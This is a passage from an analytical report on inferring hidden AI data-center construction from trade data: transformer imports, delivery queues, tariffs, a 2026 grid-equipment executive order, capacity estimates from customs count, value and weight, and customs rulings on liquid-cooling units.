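In 2025, Wood Mackenzie expected supply to fall short of US demand by 30 percent for power transformers and 10 percent for distribution transformers (Balaraman 2025, *US Faces Transformer Supply Shortfall as Power Demand Surges, WoodMac Says*). Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* puts the 2026 shortage at 15 percent for power transformers and 8 percent for substations. The firm's estimate for power transformers has halved in a year, but the substation figure is not comparable with the earlier one for distribution transformers.

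Buyers wait years for delivery. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives a wait of two to three years for power transformers, with some signs of improvement, and the Climate Leadership Council gives an average of two and a half years for transformers generally. Kizhakedath's *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (2026) cites longer Energy Department estimates of three to four years for large units at substations and power stations. According to the department, waits for distribution transformers rose from three to six months in 2019 to one to two years or more by 2024.

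A large transformer that arrives in 2026 therefore probably reflects a decision made in 2023 or 2024. Manufacturers' order books would reveal a campus to an investigator years before its main transformers reached a port. Import statistics give much less warning, though the transformers may still arrive months before the site draws full power.

The shortage also weakens the comparison between a purchase and the baseline, which depends on the build adding its transformers to what the country would have imported anyway. If every factory is working at full capacity, a new buyer can get transformers sooner only by taking someone else's place in the queue. For example, if a hidden campus outbids three power companies for 24 transformers, three substation projects are late, but total United States imports do not rise.

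### One gigawatt campus in a year's imports

A campus that draws 1,000 megawatts from the grid needs eight times as much power as the 100-megawatt cluster, including the cluster's cooling and losses. If the builder repeats the earlier design eight times, the campus needs 24 main transformers of 80 MVA and 576 unit transformers. With 300 MVA main transformers, five would be enough, since any four can carry the load of about 1,053 MVA.

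Suppose the United States imports 1,000 transformers above 10 MVA in a year, with a standard deviation of 100 after allowing for the trend. The 24 main transformers are then 2.4 percent of imports, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Five large ones are 0.5 percent, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. If 200 of the 1,000 transformers are between 60 and 100 MVA, with a standard deviation of 30, the 24 units are 12 percent of that band, or 0.8 standard deviations. The finer code more than triples the size of the signal relative to normal variation, but a rise that large would still happen by chance in roughly one year out of five.

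The import values support the same order of magnitude. Mexico is the largest supplier, with 34 percent of the value, so South Korea's $700 million must be a smaller share, and total transformer imports must exceed $2 billion a year. At the illustrative price of $2 million each, the 24 main transformers cost $48 million, or less than 2.4 percent of the total. The calculation is rough because the Mexican and Korean figures cover slightly different periods and actual prices vary widely.

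The campus's 576 small transformers are even harder to notice. The Congressional Research Service quotes an Energy Department estimate that manufacturers shipped 1.5 million distribution transformers to US buyers in 2021. If a quarter of those were imports, the campus's transformers would equal about 0.15 percent of them. Their share of imports under their ten-digit code would be higher, because that code excludes the many smaller units, but still modest.

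Market growth is a larger problem than random variation. Wood Mackenzie reports that the US market for transformers above 10 MVA has grown by nearly 300 percent since 2020, or about 26 percent a year. If imports grew at the same rate to reach 1,000, they rose by about 200 in the last year, enough for eight campuses with 24 transformers each. An error of a few percentage points in the expected growth would be larger than the hidden purchase.

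An analyst could find a hidden campus by subtracting the transformers at public campuses, such as those in Epoch AI's directory, from imports only if they knew the electrical design of most of the public sites, and whether each owner had imported the transformers, bought them from a US factory or found refurbished ones. Ten gigawatts of known campuses could need anywhere from 50 to 240 main transformers, depending on which of the two designs they use. That difference of 190 is nearly eight times the larger purchase for the hidden campus.

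The United States publishes its imports by product, partner country and customs district. Twenty-four transformers from an unusual supplier, arriving through a quiet port within a few months, could stand out in these data. But an order from a leading supplier through a busy port would not, even if the builder was not trying to hide it.

### Other buyers of the same transformers

US trade statistics don't record the buyer's industry, so they don't show how much of the growth came from data centers, power companies, renewables or factories. Growth rates for different types of transformer partly indicate this. Wind and solar farms need generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of their output for transmission. Kizhakedath quotes Wood Mackenzie figures showing that US demand for step-up transformers grew by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116 percent for substation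 transformers. In *Making the connection*, Wood Mackenzie attributes the growth in step-up transformers to renewables.

Large units of both types fall under 8504.23, so much of the growth under that code is probably unrelated to computing. A solar farm's purchases can also look like a data center's. A 200-megawatt farm might need one main transformer of a little over 200 MVA and about fifty smaller ones of 4 MVA, but not the diesel generators and chillers that a data center needs.

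Replacement is another large source of demand. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that roughly half of US distribution transformers are more than 33 years old and near the end of their useful life. The Asia Business Daily attributes the Korean sales to both AI data centers and the replacement of old grid equipment, but gives no figure for either. New factories also add to demand. According to Kizhakedath, the Energy Department's 2026 study of transmission needs lists domestic manufacturing and data centers among the reasons to build more transmission lines.

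These sources of demand can also offset each other. EE Power reports that legislation has reduced support for clean energy projects, which could lower orders for step-up transformers. If wind and solar developers bought 24 fewer transformers in the same year that a hidden campus bought 24, the total would not change. The analyst would need a forecast for every other group of buyers before treating a flat year as evidence that nobody had built a hidden campus.

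### Duties that move purchases

Until recently, import duties gave buyers little reason to change their plans. The ordinary US duty is 1.6 percent on liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA and zero on smaller ones. In August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added 407 product codes to the steel and aluminum duties, which at the time applied to the metal content of the goods. Mondaq's *Additional Steel and Aluminum Derivative Products* lists electrical transformers among the additions.

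The tariff rules changed again in 2026. *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (Trump, 2026) describes a temporary 15 percent rate for fixed industrial machinery and power equipment. The White House's *Annex III* (2026) lists liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA as eligible for this rate. The duty rises to 25 percent on January 1, 2028, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*.

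On a $2 million transformer, the increase costs the importer $200,000. Buyers expecting delivery in early 2028 therefore have a reason to ask for it in December 2027. If the country imports 250 large transformers a quarter and a third of those due in the first quarter of 2028 arrive early, the last quarter of 2027 gains 83 transformers. That is more than three one-gigawatt campuses need under the 80 MVA design, even though nothing extra has been built. A fall of the same size would follow, but an analyst watching monthly figures would see the rise first.

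The queues limit how far buyers can bring their purchases forward. A buyer who orders in late 2026 and waits two or three years will miss the deadline. The incentive mainly affects transformers already on order or in stock, so it should shift arrivals by weeks or months.

Duties also change which countries the imports come from. EE Power reported in 2025 that an exemption for goods complying with the North American trade agreement had made Mexican and Canadian suppliers more attractive, and that manufacturers were importing more finished cores from both countries. Imported cores are not recorded under the transformer codes, although the finished transformer goes to the same site.

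The antidumping duties on Korean transformers are an older example. The Bureau of Industry and Security identified Korean-owned Hyundai as the largest US producer of large power transformers, and quoted the company's statement that its Alabama factory would help it deal with the duties. When Hyundai supplies a transformer from Alabama instead of Korea, US imports fall by one, but the customer's building plans don't change.

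### The 2026 order on foreign grid equipment

In May 2020, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply the country. Executive Order 14420 followed on August 26, 2026. Its text, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), prohibits a transaction only if it began after the date of the order and the secretary of energy determines that the equipment has ties to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. News reports and market analysts often call the order a ban, which overstates its scope.

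The covered countries include China, which matters most for transformers, and Russia. Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026) lists both and gives December 24, 2026 as the deadline for the detailed rules. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 countries and notes that most of them are not typical suppliers to the power industry.

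It is uncertain how far the order applies to data centers. It lists substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies for critical infrastructure, all of which a large cluster's operator may buy. It covers transmission lines of 69 kV or more and excludes local distribution. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order leaves unclear whether the 69 kV threshold applies to anything besides lines. Wood Mackenzie also considers it unclear how the definition applies to data centers. A site with its own 138 kV substation may be covered, while one that takes power at 34.5 kV may well fall outside the order.

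Before the order, transformer imports from China were probably a better sign of data center construction than total US imports. Wood Mackenzie reports that utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since the first restrictions, while data centers have turned to them for units of 100 MVA or more to shorten the wait. If so, most of the power companies that dominate the other rows were not buying the Chinese transformers imported under 8504.23.0080, and a rise in those imports was more likely to come from computing. Such a rise was still far from proof, because factories and private energy developers could also buy Chinese transformers.

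The order may make imports of Chinese transformers a less reliable indicator of data-center construction. Buyers already awaiting Chinese transformers might bring deliveries forward in case the rules turn out to be strict. Later buyers might switch to suppliers in South Korea or Mexico, where the import data would mix their purchases with those of utilities. Imports from China could then rise sharply and collapse within a year while data-center construction continued at the same pace. An analyst could mistake the collapse for a slowdown in construction, or a matching rise in imports from South Korea for additional construction.

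The order covers equipment from any company controlled by a covered government, wherever its factory is, but trade statistics record the country of origin. If a Chinese-controlled company made transformers in Mexico, customs would count them as Mexican even though the order could apply to them. A fall in imports from China therefore wouldn't show that buyers had stopped buying from Chinese suppliers.

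The rules could eventually produce better evidence than the import totals. The order allows the secretary to license otherwise prohibited transactions, and calls for recommendations on how to identify and inventory risky equipment already in use. A license application would probably name the buyer, the supplier and the transformer, and an inventory could give the transformer's location. If the rules cover data centers, the US government may soon have records that link individual large transformers to specific sites, although outsiders would probably not see them.

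## Inferring capacity from China's record transformer exports of 2025

An investigator who finds an unusual rise in transformer imports needs to know how much load the new equipment could carry. Trade statistics record value, number of items and weight but not megawatts, so the investigator has to estimate capacity from those figures. China is the largest maker of transformers, and its 2025 export figures show how badly wrong such an estimate can be.

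### 315,000 transformers, most of them small

According to People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026), China exported more than 64.6 billion yuan of transformers in 2025, at an average of about 205,000 yuan each. Dividing the total by the average gives about 315,000 items. If each were an 80 MVA main transformer like those in the 100-megawatt cluster, together they could carry about 24,000 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all the world's power stations. The average price, about $28,000, is only 1.4 percent of the $2 million assumed for an 80 MVA unit.

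The total may cover only liquid-filled transformers. CCTV News' *顶压前行、逆势增长 出口商品清单看中国外贸新变化* (2026) lists "transformers" as one of more than 200 main export items but doesn't give the customs codes it covers. The item can't include the dry transformers inside household appliances, which cost a few yuan each and would pull the average far below 205,000 yuan. *China Export Data for Large Liquid Dielectric Transformers Under HS Code 850423*, by the trade data firm TradeInt, puts China's 2025 exports of liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA at $5.50 billion. TradeInt's page on medium-sized units (650 kVA to 10 MVA) gives $2.93 billion, and its page on small ones gives $0.91 billion. The three add up to $9.33 billion, close to the $9.29 billion that People's Daily gives for the whole item.

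The match may be partly luck, because the figure for medium-sized units looks too high. *China Export*, a list of monthly customs values from the data company CEIC, shows 1.11 billion yuan for these units in November 2025, and CEIC gives 1.21 billion for December 2024. Twelve such months would total about $1.9 billion. Other reports give different dollar totals for all transformer exports. Pan (2026), in *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom*, converts the same 64.6 billion yuan into only $8.9 billion, evidently at another exchange rate. A machine-written timeline in Caixin Global's *China's power equipment exports jump 26%* (2026) gives $7.7 billion and a faster rise, so it probably covers fewer goods.

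TradeInt's figures are still good enough to show how uneven the mix is. If the units above 10 MVA cost $1 million each on average and the medium-sized ones $50,000, there were about 5,500 of the former and 59,000 of the latter. That leaves about 250,000 small transformers to account for the remaining $0.91 billion, or $3,600 each, which is the price of a pole-mounted transformer that supplies a few houses. On these assumptions, the large units were less than 2 percent of the items and nearly 60 percent of the value. Huanqiu's *中国变压器走俏全球* reports that a manufacturer in the city of Pingdingshan has shipped more than 30 transformers a day abroad in 2026. At that rate it would export about 11,000 a year, too many for all of them to be large units.

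The record came mostly from a higher average price per transformer. Export value rose by nearly 36 percent and the average price by about a third, so the number of transformers grew by only about 2 percent. The average price could have risen because the same transformers cost more or because buyers chose larger ones. Exported capacity grew by about 2 percent if the increase was all inflation, and by nearly 36 percent if the price per MVA stayed the same. Pan attributes the growth to AI computing, which may well be right for some of the large units, but the customs figures don't identify the users.

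Partial-year figures can also mislead. DirectIndustry's *Chinese Transformer Exports Hit Record High, Tianan Accelerates Global Expansion* (2026), a manufacturer's news item, gives exports of 13.8 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026, up 43 percent. Four such quarters would make 55 billion yuan, less than the total for 2025 despite the reported growth. Either the first quarter is always weak or the two figures cover different goods.

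### Eight thousand transformers for the United States

ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying Bloomberg, reports that 8,000 Chinese transformers reached the United States between January and October 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022, but it does not give their sizes. *Report Finds US AI Data Centers Rely on Chinese Power Gear*, a summary by the aggregator Ground News, calls them "high-power" and says utilities imported them. This is hard to reconcile with Wood Mackenzie's finding that utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers.

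The value of China's exports limits how large the 8,000 transformers can have been. At $2 million each, 8,000 main transformers would cost $16 billion, well above China's transformer exports to the entire world. Caixin Global's figures give a tighter limit. The United States took 6.3 percent of China's $37.4 billion of power equipment exports in 2025, or about $2.4 billion, which includes everything from switchgear to cable. The 8,000 transformers therefore cost at most about $295,000 each on average. The whole sum would have bought fewer than 1,200 units of 80 MVA.

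If all 8,000 were instead 2.5 MVA unit transformers, they would total 20,000 MVA. That is enough for 111 clusters with 100 megawatts of servers each, or about 14 gigawatts including cooling and losses. ServerNews cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to 12 gigawatts of US data centers are due in 2026. The 8,000 units could therefore supply all of those sites if they were unit transformers of this size, but almost none if most were pole-mounted.

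The imports were probably a mixture of large and small transformers, with the few large ones providing most of the capacity. Wood Mackenzie says the US market for 100 MVA units has grown tremendously since 2023. If 300 of the 8,000 transformers were that size and the rest averaged 1 MVA, the 300 would be less than 4% of the units but about four-fifths of the capacity. The number of imports has risen fivefold since 2022, but their total capacity may not have. It could even have fallen if the 1,500 transformers imported in 2022 were mainly large.

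### Three estimators

An analyst with the full row of a trade table can do better than this, because each of its three quantities supports an estimate of the transformers' combined capacity. Let *N* be the number of transformers, *V* their total value, *W* their total weight, and *C* their combined capacity in MVA.

The count gives limits. If the tariff code covers ratings from *a* to *b*, then

*N × a ≤ C ≤ N × b*

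This assumes only that the importer chose the right code, but a wider band gives wider limits, and a code with no upper boundary gives no upper limit for the estimate.

The value gives a single figure:

*C = V / p*

where *p* is the price per MVA. The 80 MVA transformer at $2 million implies *p* = $25,000. Small transformers cost more per MVA than large ones, so *p* has to come from units of about the right size.

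The weight estimate rests on geometry. Take a transformer and enlarge every dimension by a factor *k*. The voltage on each turn of the winding depends on how much magnetic flux the core can carry, and steel can only take so much flux per square centimeter, so the voltage grows with the core's cross-section, or *k²*. The current in the winding likewise grows with the cross-section of the copper, another *k²*. Power is voltage times current and grows as *k⁴*, while mass grows with volume, or *k³*. Mass is therefore proportional to the rating raised to the power of three-quarters. A transformer with twice the rating weighs about 1.7 times as much, not twice. Turned round, and applied to *N* units of similar size, the rule becomes

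*C = N × R × (W / (N × M))^(4/3)*

where *R* and *M* are the rating and weight of a reference transformer, for example 80 MVA and 100 tonnes. An error of 10 percent in the weight becomes an error of about 14 percent in the capacity.

Customs offices collect transformer weights. Treayo, a tariff look-up site, lists both items and kilograms as China's statutory units for transformers of 650 kVA to 10 MVA, and the Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8504.21* lists the same two units for Japan's smallest class of liquid-filled transformers.

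The weight formula underestimates capacity when a row mixes transformers of different sizes. For example, one 200 MVA transformer and nine of 12 MVA have a combined capacity of 308 MVA, and they weigh about 416 tonnes if each obeys the three-quarter rule exactly. The formula treats them as ten identical units of 42 tonnes and gives only 248 MVA. The average also hides the 200 MVA transformer, which is the one an investigator would most want to find.

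### One purchase through all three

Suppose the cluster's three 80 MVA transformers come from China. The builder pays $2.6 million each because prices have risen, and the factory ships them without oil, so each weighs 82 tonnes instead of 100. The trade table then contains three items with a total value of $7.8 million and a total weight of 246 tonnes. The analyst doesn't know the ratings and starts from the reference values of $25,000 per MVA and 100 tonnes for 80 MVA.

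| Method | What the analyst assumes | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Only that each unit exceeds 10 MVA | 30 MVA or more |
| Count | Each unit falls in the US band of 60 to 100 MVA | 180 to 300 MVA |
| Value | $25,000 per MVA | 312 MVA |
| Value | $44,750 per MVA, after US price inflation | 174 MVA |
| Weight | The recorded weight includes the oil | 184 MVA |
| Weight | 18 tonnes of oil per unit traveled separately | 240 MVA |
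| True capacity | | 240 MVA |

The weight estimate is exact in the last case only because the example's reference transformer is identical to the ones shipped. Real designs of the same rating differ in weight. If an ordinary 80 MVA unit weighed 130 tonnes with its oil, and the analyst corrected for the oil, the estimate would be 169 MVA.

Comparing the value-based and weight-based estimates is more informative than averaging them. The shipment cost about $32 per kilogram, while the reference transformer costs $20. From that gap, an analyst can tell that something has raised the price or reduced the weight, and can investigate which before settling on a capacity. Here both have happened, so the estimate from uncorrected value is too high and the estimate from uncorrected weight is too low.

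Estimating the site's load requires a further assumption about how heavily the transformers are used. If they all ran at full load, which would happen only if the builder kept no spares, the highest estimate would imply a site of 296 megawatts. In the cluster's actual design, 240 MVA of main transformers serve a load of 132 MVA. Applying that ratio to the table's lowest value above 30 MVA gives 91 megawatts. The true figure is 125 megawatts. At the cluster's ratio of servers to total load, the range of 91 to 296 megawatts corresponds to roughly 56,000 to 182,000 H100s, compared with a true count of 77,000. Allowing for newer chips would widen the range further.

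### Where the errors come from

Price is the least stable of the three quantities. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster also relaying Bloomberg, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF estimates US transformer prices are about 79 percent above their levels before 2021. An analyst who used a price from before 2021 would overestimate capacity by the same percentage. But using the current US price can underestimate capacity, as in the table, because a buyer in another country, or one who signed early, may have paid much less.

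Material costs are no longer a good guide to transformer prices. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* notes that steel and copper used to drive prices, but suppliers' margins on power transformers have since risen fourfold. If a maker's margin was $10 on a $100 sale, quadrupling that amount raises the price to $130 even if its costs don't change.

Sales between affiliates also distort the declared value. When a manufacturer ships to its own sales company abroad, the two set the price partly with taxes and duties in mind. If the sales company pays 20 percent less than the final customer will, the analyst's estimate is 20 percent too low. The best argument for using weight is that these pricing decisions don't affect it.

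A transformer's weight depends on its voltage and design as well as its capacity. A higher-voltage transformer needs thicker insulation and wider gaps between its parts, so it weighs and costs more than a lower-voltage one of equal rating. An autotransformer is lighter than an ordinary transformer of the same rating because its two windings share some of their turns. It needs only the core and copper for a fraction of its rating, equal to one minus the ratio of the lower voltage to the higher. Between 765 and 345 kilovolts, that fraction is 0.55, so an autotransformer could carry 500 MVA with the core and copper of an ordinary 275 MVA unit, and the weight formula would underestimate its capacity by nearly half. Customs codes for transformers don't record voltage or design, so neither source of error can be identified from a customs row.

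The declared weight of a large transformer may also leave out its oil and some of its components. Manufacturers usually drain the transformer for the journey, and the oil may come from a local supplier. Radiators and bushings (the insulated terminals on top) often travel in separate crates, and a broker may declare them as parts. According to CEIC's list, China exported 907 million yuan of parts for ordinary transformers in November 2025, about four-fifths as much as its exports of complete units between 650 kVA and 10 MVA that month. EE Power reports that monthly US imports of cores rose from $10 million in 2018 to $40 million in 2025. An analyst who adds the parts back in will recover some of the missing weight, but will also count many spare parts for transformers that are decades old.

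Even the rating can be ambiguous, because many large transformers have one rating with all their fans running and a lower one without them, for example 80 and 48 MVA. If the importer declares the lower figure, the unit falls outside the US band for 60 to 100 MVA.

### Hyosung's orders as a check

An actual contract should help establish the price per MVA. In September 2026, the South Korean manufacturer Hyosung Heavy Industries announced two orders from large US technology companies for new AI data centers in the northern and southern United States. Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) puts the orders at $163 million for 765-kilovolt transformers and $124 million for 345-kilovolt ones. Together, they equal about two-fifths of all South Korean manufacturers' expected 2025 US sales in this class.

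The announcement doesn't give ratings, weights or the number of units, so capacity can only be estimated from the value of the orders. At $25,000 per MVA, the orders would cover 11,480 MVA, or up to 10.9 gigawatts of load. That is close to the 12 gigawatts Sightline Climate expected for the whole country in 2026, which is a good reason to think the reference price is too low. Adjusting the price for US inflation lowers the estimate to 6,400 MVA. If the extreme voltages also double the price, the estimate falls to 3,200 MVA, which would serve about 1.7 gigawatts with the cluster's allowance for spares. The estimates differ by a factor of more than six, even though the purchase's price, voltage and purpose are all public.

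The calculation also works backward, from capacity to price. If each order equips a one-gigawatt campus with five 300 MVA transformers, the price per MVA would be about $109,000 at 765 kilovolts and $83,000 at 345, three to four times the reference. The campuses may be much bigger than that, or such transformers may really be that expensive. The contract value may also include delivery, installation and testing, most of which the customs value would leave out. If any of the power passes through a 765-kilovolt unit and then a 345-kilovolt one at the same site, adding the two orders counts that power twice.

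If the units are imported, the customs record will give their count and weight, which the announcement lacks, and should narrow the range considerably. But Hyosung has owned a transformer factory in Tennessee since 2020, and Evertiq doesn't report which plant will build the units, so there may never be an import record.

### China's finer lines

China's export data remove some of this uncertainty for the largest transformers. CEIC's list includes separate export lines for liquid-filled transformers of 220 to 330 MVA, 330 to 400 MVA, and 500 MVA or more, whereas the top US band starts at 100 MVA and has no upper limit. Ten transformers in China's 220 to 330 MVA line must total between 2,200 and 3,300 MVA, which is a tighter estimate than value or weight would usually give. An analyst can also use these lines for exports to countries whose own codes are coarse. In Treayo's comparison of tariffs,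 Japan, South Korea, Australia, Brazil and Mexico don't divide transformers above 10 MVA. India divides them at 50 MVA, and Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines at 15 MVA.

Normal trade in these tariff lines is also small. China's exports of 220 to 330 MVA transformers to all countries came to 277 million yuan in November 2025, or about $39 million. At $25,000 per MVA, that is 1,560 MVA, or five to seven transformers. A one-gigawatt campus built with five 300 MVA units would need 1,500 MVA. If all five left China in one month, they would roughly double that month's exports, and they would still make up 6 to 8 percent of a full year's exports.

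However, the line is very irregular. Its value was 369 million yuan in November 2024, a third more than in November 2025, although China's total transformer exports grew strongly between those months. The line for 500 MVA and above rose from 173 million yuan in December 2024 to 528 million in November 2025. A few transformers for one power company can cause swings this large. CEIC's series also combine all destinations and give values without counts, so an analyst would need the underlying customs tables to see which countries received the additional exports.

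A builder who chooses 80 MVA units avoids these lines. CEIC shows no line between 10 and 220 MVA, though the boundaries imply at least one. The lines it does show total perhaps $1.6 billion a year, which leaves roughly $3.9 billion of TradeInt's $5.50 billion for smaller units. At $2 million each, the campus's 24 main transformers would be about 1 percent of that remainder. If a single line covers 10 to 220 MVA, a count of 24 units would show only that their combined capacity is between 240 and 5,280 MVA.

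China's codes are more helpful with backup power. CEIC lists diesel generating sets above 2 MVA separately, with exports of 623 million yuan in December 2024. The cluster's generators would therefore be counted separately from sets just over 1 MVA, whereas the United States groups them together.

These lines exclude Chinese factories' domestic sales, including any equipment sold for a cluster inside China. Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026) puts the industry's output at more than 300 billion yuan, so exports were only about a fifth of it.

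## Coolant distribution units and the missing tariff code for liquid cooling

Many kinds of customers buy transformers, so a rise in transformer imports rarely points to a data center. Coolant distribution units (CDUs), the cabinets that circulate liquid to the chips, have far fewer buyers, since solar farms and most factories don't need them. A rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, which is too much for air alone to cool in practice, so a large order of CDUs is a fairly specific sign of dense computing. But CDUs have no tariff code of their own. US customs rulings, which settle the code for a particular product, show which codes they are classified under instead.

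### Fujitsu's mainframe

The problem predates AI clusters. In the 1990s, Fujitsu imported CDUs that worked only with the Amdahl 5995M, a mainframe computer. Each one pumped deionized water through hoses to the processor and back, and fans blew the heat from the returning water into the room. Fujitsu declared the CDUs as units of a computer, under heading 8471, or as computer parts, under heading 8473. The U.S. Customs Service reclassified them under heading 8419, which covers machinery that treats materials by changing their temperature. At the time, the duty was zero on computer parts, 3.7 percent on other computer units and 4.2 percent on the code that customs chose.

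In *Fujitsu America, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Carman (2004) of the Court of International Trade ruled for the customs service. Both sides agreed that heading 8471 described the CDU, but they disagreed about whether heading 8419 did too. This mattered because, under Note 2 to chapter 84 of the tariff, a machine that fits one heading between 8401 and 8424 and another between 8425 and 8480 belongs under the earlier one. Most of the earlier headings cover general functions, such as pumping, refrigerating and heating, while computers are among the later ones. A machine that is both a cooler and a unit of a computer is therefore classified as a cooler.

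Fujitsu argued that the CDU contained no refrigeration equipment, did not "treat" any material, and was meant to prevent a temperature change. Carman held that it was enough for cooler water to draw heat out of the chips. Fujitsu appealed and lost again in September 2005. In *Fujitsu America v. US*, Chief Judge Michel (2005) reasoned that the code depends on what the CDU itself does, not on its goal or on what the computer does at the same time. The chips counted as "materials" even though they were finished products, because the same heading covers sterilizers for finished surgical instruments.

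The government conceded that the CDU was solely or principally part of a computer, but the CDU still did not receive a computer tariff code. Note 2 is part of the international Harmonized System, so other countries should reach the same result, although their customs authorities interpret the note for themselves.

### From the mainframe to the AI rack

The agency, now called U.S. Customs and Border Protection, has since classified equipment much closer to what an AI cluster uses. Its *Request for reconsideration of NY 279024* (2020) concerns a liquid-cooling module for data-center racks, with pumps, a fan, leak detection and a small screen. A customs broker argued that the module should be classified as a computer accessory because it was designed for one make of rack and drew power from the rack. The agency replied that a machine with its own tariff heading can't count as a part of another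 machine, and that the module's only function was cooling. It also saw no technical reason why the module couldn't cool other devices connected to the same pipes.

*The tariff classification of a Coolant Distribution Unit from Mexico* (2024) is a ruling on a floor-standing CDU from Boyd Corporation. According to the letter, the unit cools components including high-power processors and GPUs, so an AI cluster might use this kind of CDU. Boyd suggested heading 9032, for automatic control instruments, because the cabinet contains a controller that adjusts the pumps and valves. The agency considered the controller only one part of the system and classified the unit under 8419.89.9585. That code's description ends with "For other materials", which means anything except food, drinks, rubber and plastics.

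Those words cover a wide range of machinery. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a temperature control unit from South Korea* (2026) puts a unit for semiconductor and display factories on the same tariff line. The unit weighs 160 kilograms, pumps coolant through a factory's machines and transfers their heat to the building's water, much as a CDU does for chips. A second ruling with the same title, from May 2026, classifies a simpler model the same way. Other rulings under the code cover laboratory thermal cyclers, equipment for making battery electrolyte, and machinery for a fishmeal plant.

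The semiconductor equipment causes the most trouble for an investigator, because a new chip factory buys many temperature-control units within a short period, and governments that attract AI data centers often try to attract chip factories too. A rise in trade under this tariff line could easily come from either type of facility.

Suppose, for illustration, that the line contains 10,000 machines a year at an average of $20,000, or $200 million in total, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Suppose also that the 100-megawatt cluster's 100 CDUs cost $100,000 each. They add 1 percent to the number of machines and 5 percent to their total value, which is half a standard deviation. The average price rises by about 4 percent, but a few expensive machines for a chip factory could have the same effect.

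### Honest mistakes

These calculations assume that importers declare CDUs under the right code. Fujitsu used headings 8471 and 8473, the broker for the rack module wanted 8473, and Boyd suggested 9032. None proposed 8419. Importers tend to ask for a ruling when the answer is doubtful, so these three cases are weak evidence of how often importers make mistakes. But they show that companies acting in good faith with expert advice can choose three different wrong headings for similar machines.

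Heading 8419 contains another plausible line for CDUs. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a cold plate from China* (2025) mentions code 8419.89.9540, for machinery "Designed for cooling". The agency put Boyd's CDU under "other materials" without explaining why it did not use the cooling line, which seems to fit a CDU and which an importer could easily choose.

A ruling applies only to the product in the letter, so other importers may keep using a different code until customs corrects them or they hear of the ruling. Suppose 1,000 CDUs enter the country every year, half of them under the wrong code. If every importer switches to the right code, the number of CDUs recorded under it doubles from 500 to 1,000 while actual imports stay the same. An analyst who didn't know about the ruling could mistake the correction for a surge in construction. Corrections can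 also take years. Fujitsu filed its first protests between 1995 and 1997 and lost its final appeal in 2005.

The ruling letters usually name the importer, the product and the country of origin, and describe how the equipment works, which is more detail than the trade totals give. An investigator can use them to compile a list of CDU suppliers and look for those suppliers in shipment-level records. But the letters don't name the final customers, and a secretive builder could buy from a supplier that never requested a ruling because it already knew which code to use.

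### Plates that touch the chips

At the other end of the cooling loop, liquid flows through narrow channels in cold plates, the metal blocks that sit directly on the chips. The 2025 ruling is about a cold plate for an electric vehicle's battery. The agency decided that the plate was "not a machine or system", which ruled out heading 8419. Because the plate fitted only one battery assembly, the agency classified it as a battery part under 8507.90.

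By the same reasoning, a plate that fits only a particular processor would probably be a computer part. Earlier rulings support this. In its 2020 letter, the agency cited a 2010 decision that classified three liquid coolers as computer parts under 8473.30. The coolers mounted on a computer's motherboard and touched the processor. Michel also discussed a 2002 ruling that gave the same classification to a heat sink, a finned metal block designed for Intel's Pentium processor.

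The boundary isn't entirely clear, because U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified another liquid cooler for processors under 8419.89.95 in 2006. A bare plate is a simpler case than a cooler with its own pump, but importers of combined units may reasonably disagree about which precedent applies.

Code 8473.30 refers to computers, so it seems more promising than "other materials", but it also covers memory modules and many of the circuit boards that carry AI chips. A plate that costs a few hundred dollars would be hard to notice beside a board that costs tens of thousands. If the server manufacturer has already installed the plates, customs records only the server.

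### One cooling system under many codes

In 2025, a company called DeepCoolAI asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) how to classify two containers of equipment for one Chinese-made cooling station. The first held a tank of chilled water and a pump, to keep water circulating for about five minutes if the chiller lost power. The company's broker suggested the code for refrigeration parts. CBP rejected that code in *The tariff classification of a cold storage module from China* (2025) because the tank only stored water that another machine had already chilled. No other heading in chapter 84 described the module, so CBP classified it under 8479.89, which covers machines that the tariff doesn't specify elsewhere.

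The second container held power-distribution and control equipment. Five weeks after the first ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a containerized control module from China* (2025) placed it under 8537.10, which also covers low-voltage switchboards for all kinds of buildings and factories. The station's chiller would normally fall under heading 8418. The company's name suggests it sells to AI data centers, but the rulings refer only to an industrial cooling system.

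The code can also depend on what arrives in the same shipment. If several components together perform one clearly defined function, a tariff note assigns them all the code for that function. DeepCoolAI's tank, pump and water-treatment equipment shared one code for this reason. The importer of the South Korean temperature units had suggested heading 8537 for their separate controllers, but the agency put each controller under 8419 because it came with the machine it controlled. A controller shipped without its machine would probably fall under 8537.

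Customs can classify an incomplete cooling system as parts. A ruling republished by Base, a site that collects US government records, concerns the outdoor unit of a heat pump. Customs classified the unit as air-conditioning parts under 8415.90 because the indoor unit was to come separately, even though the outdoor unit contained the compressor, condenser and fan. A count of complete air conditioners would miss it.

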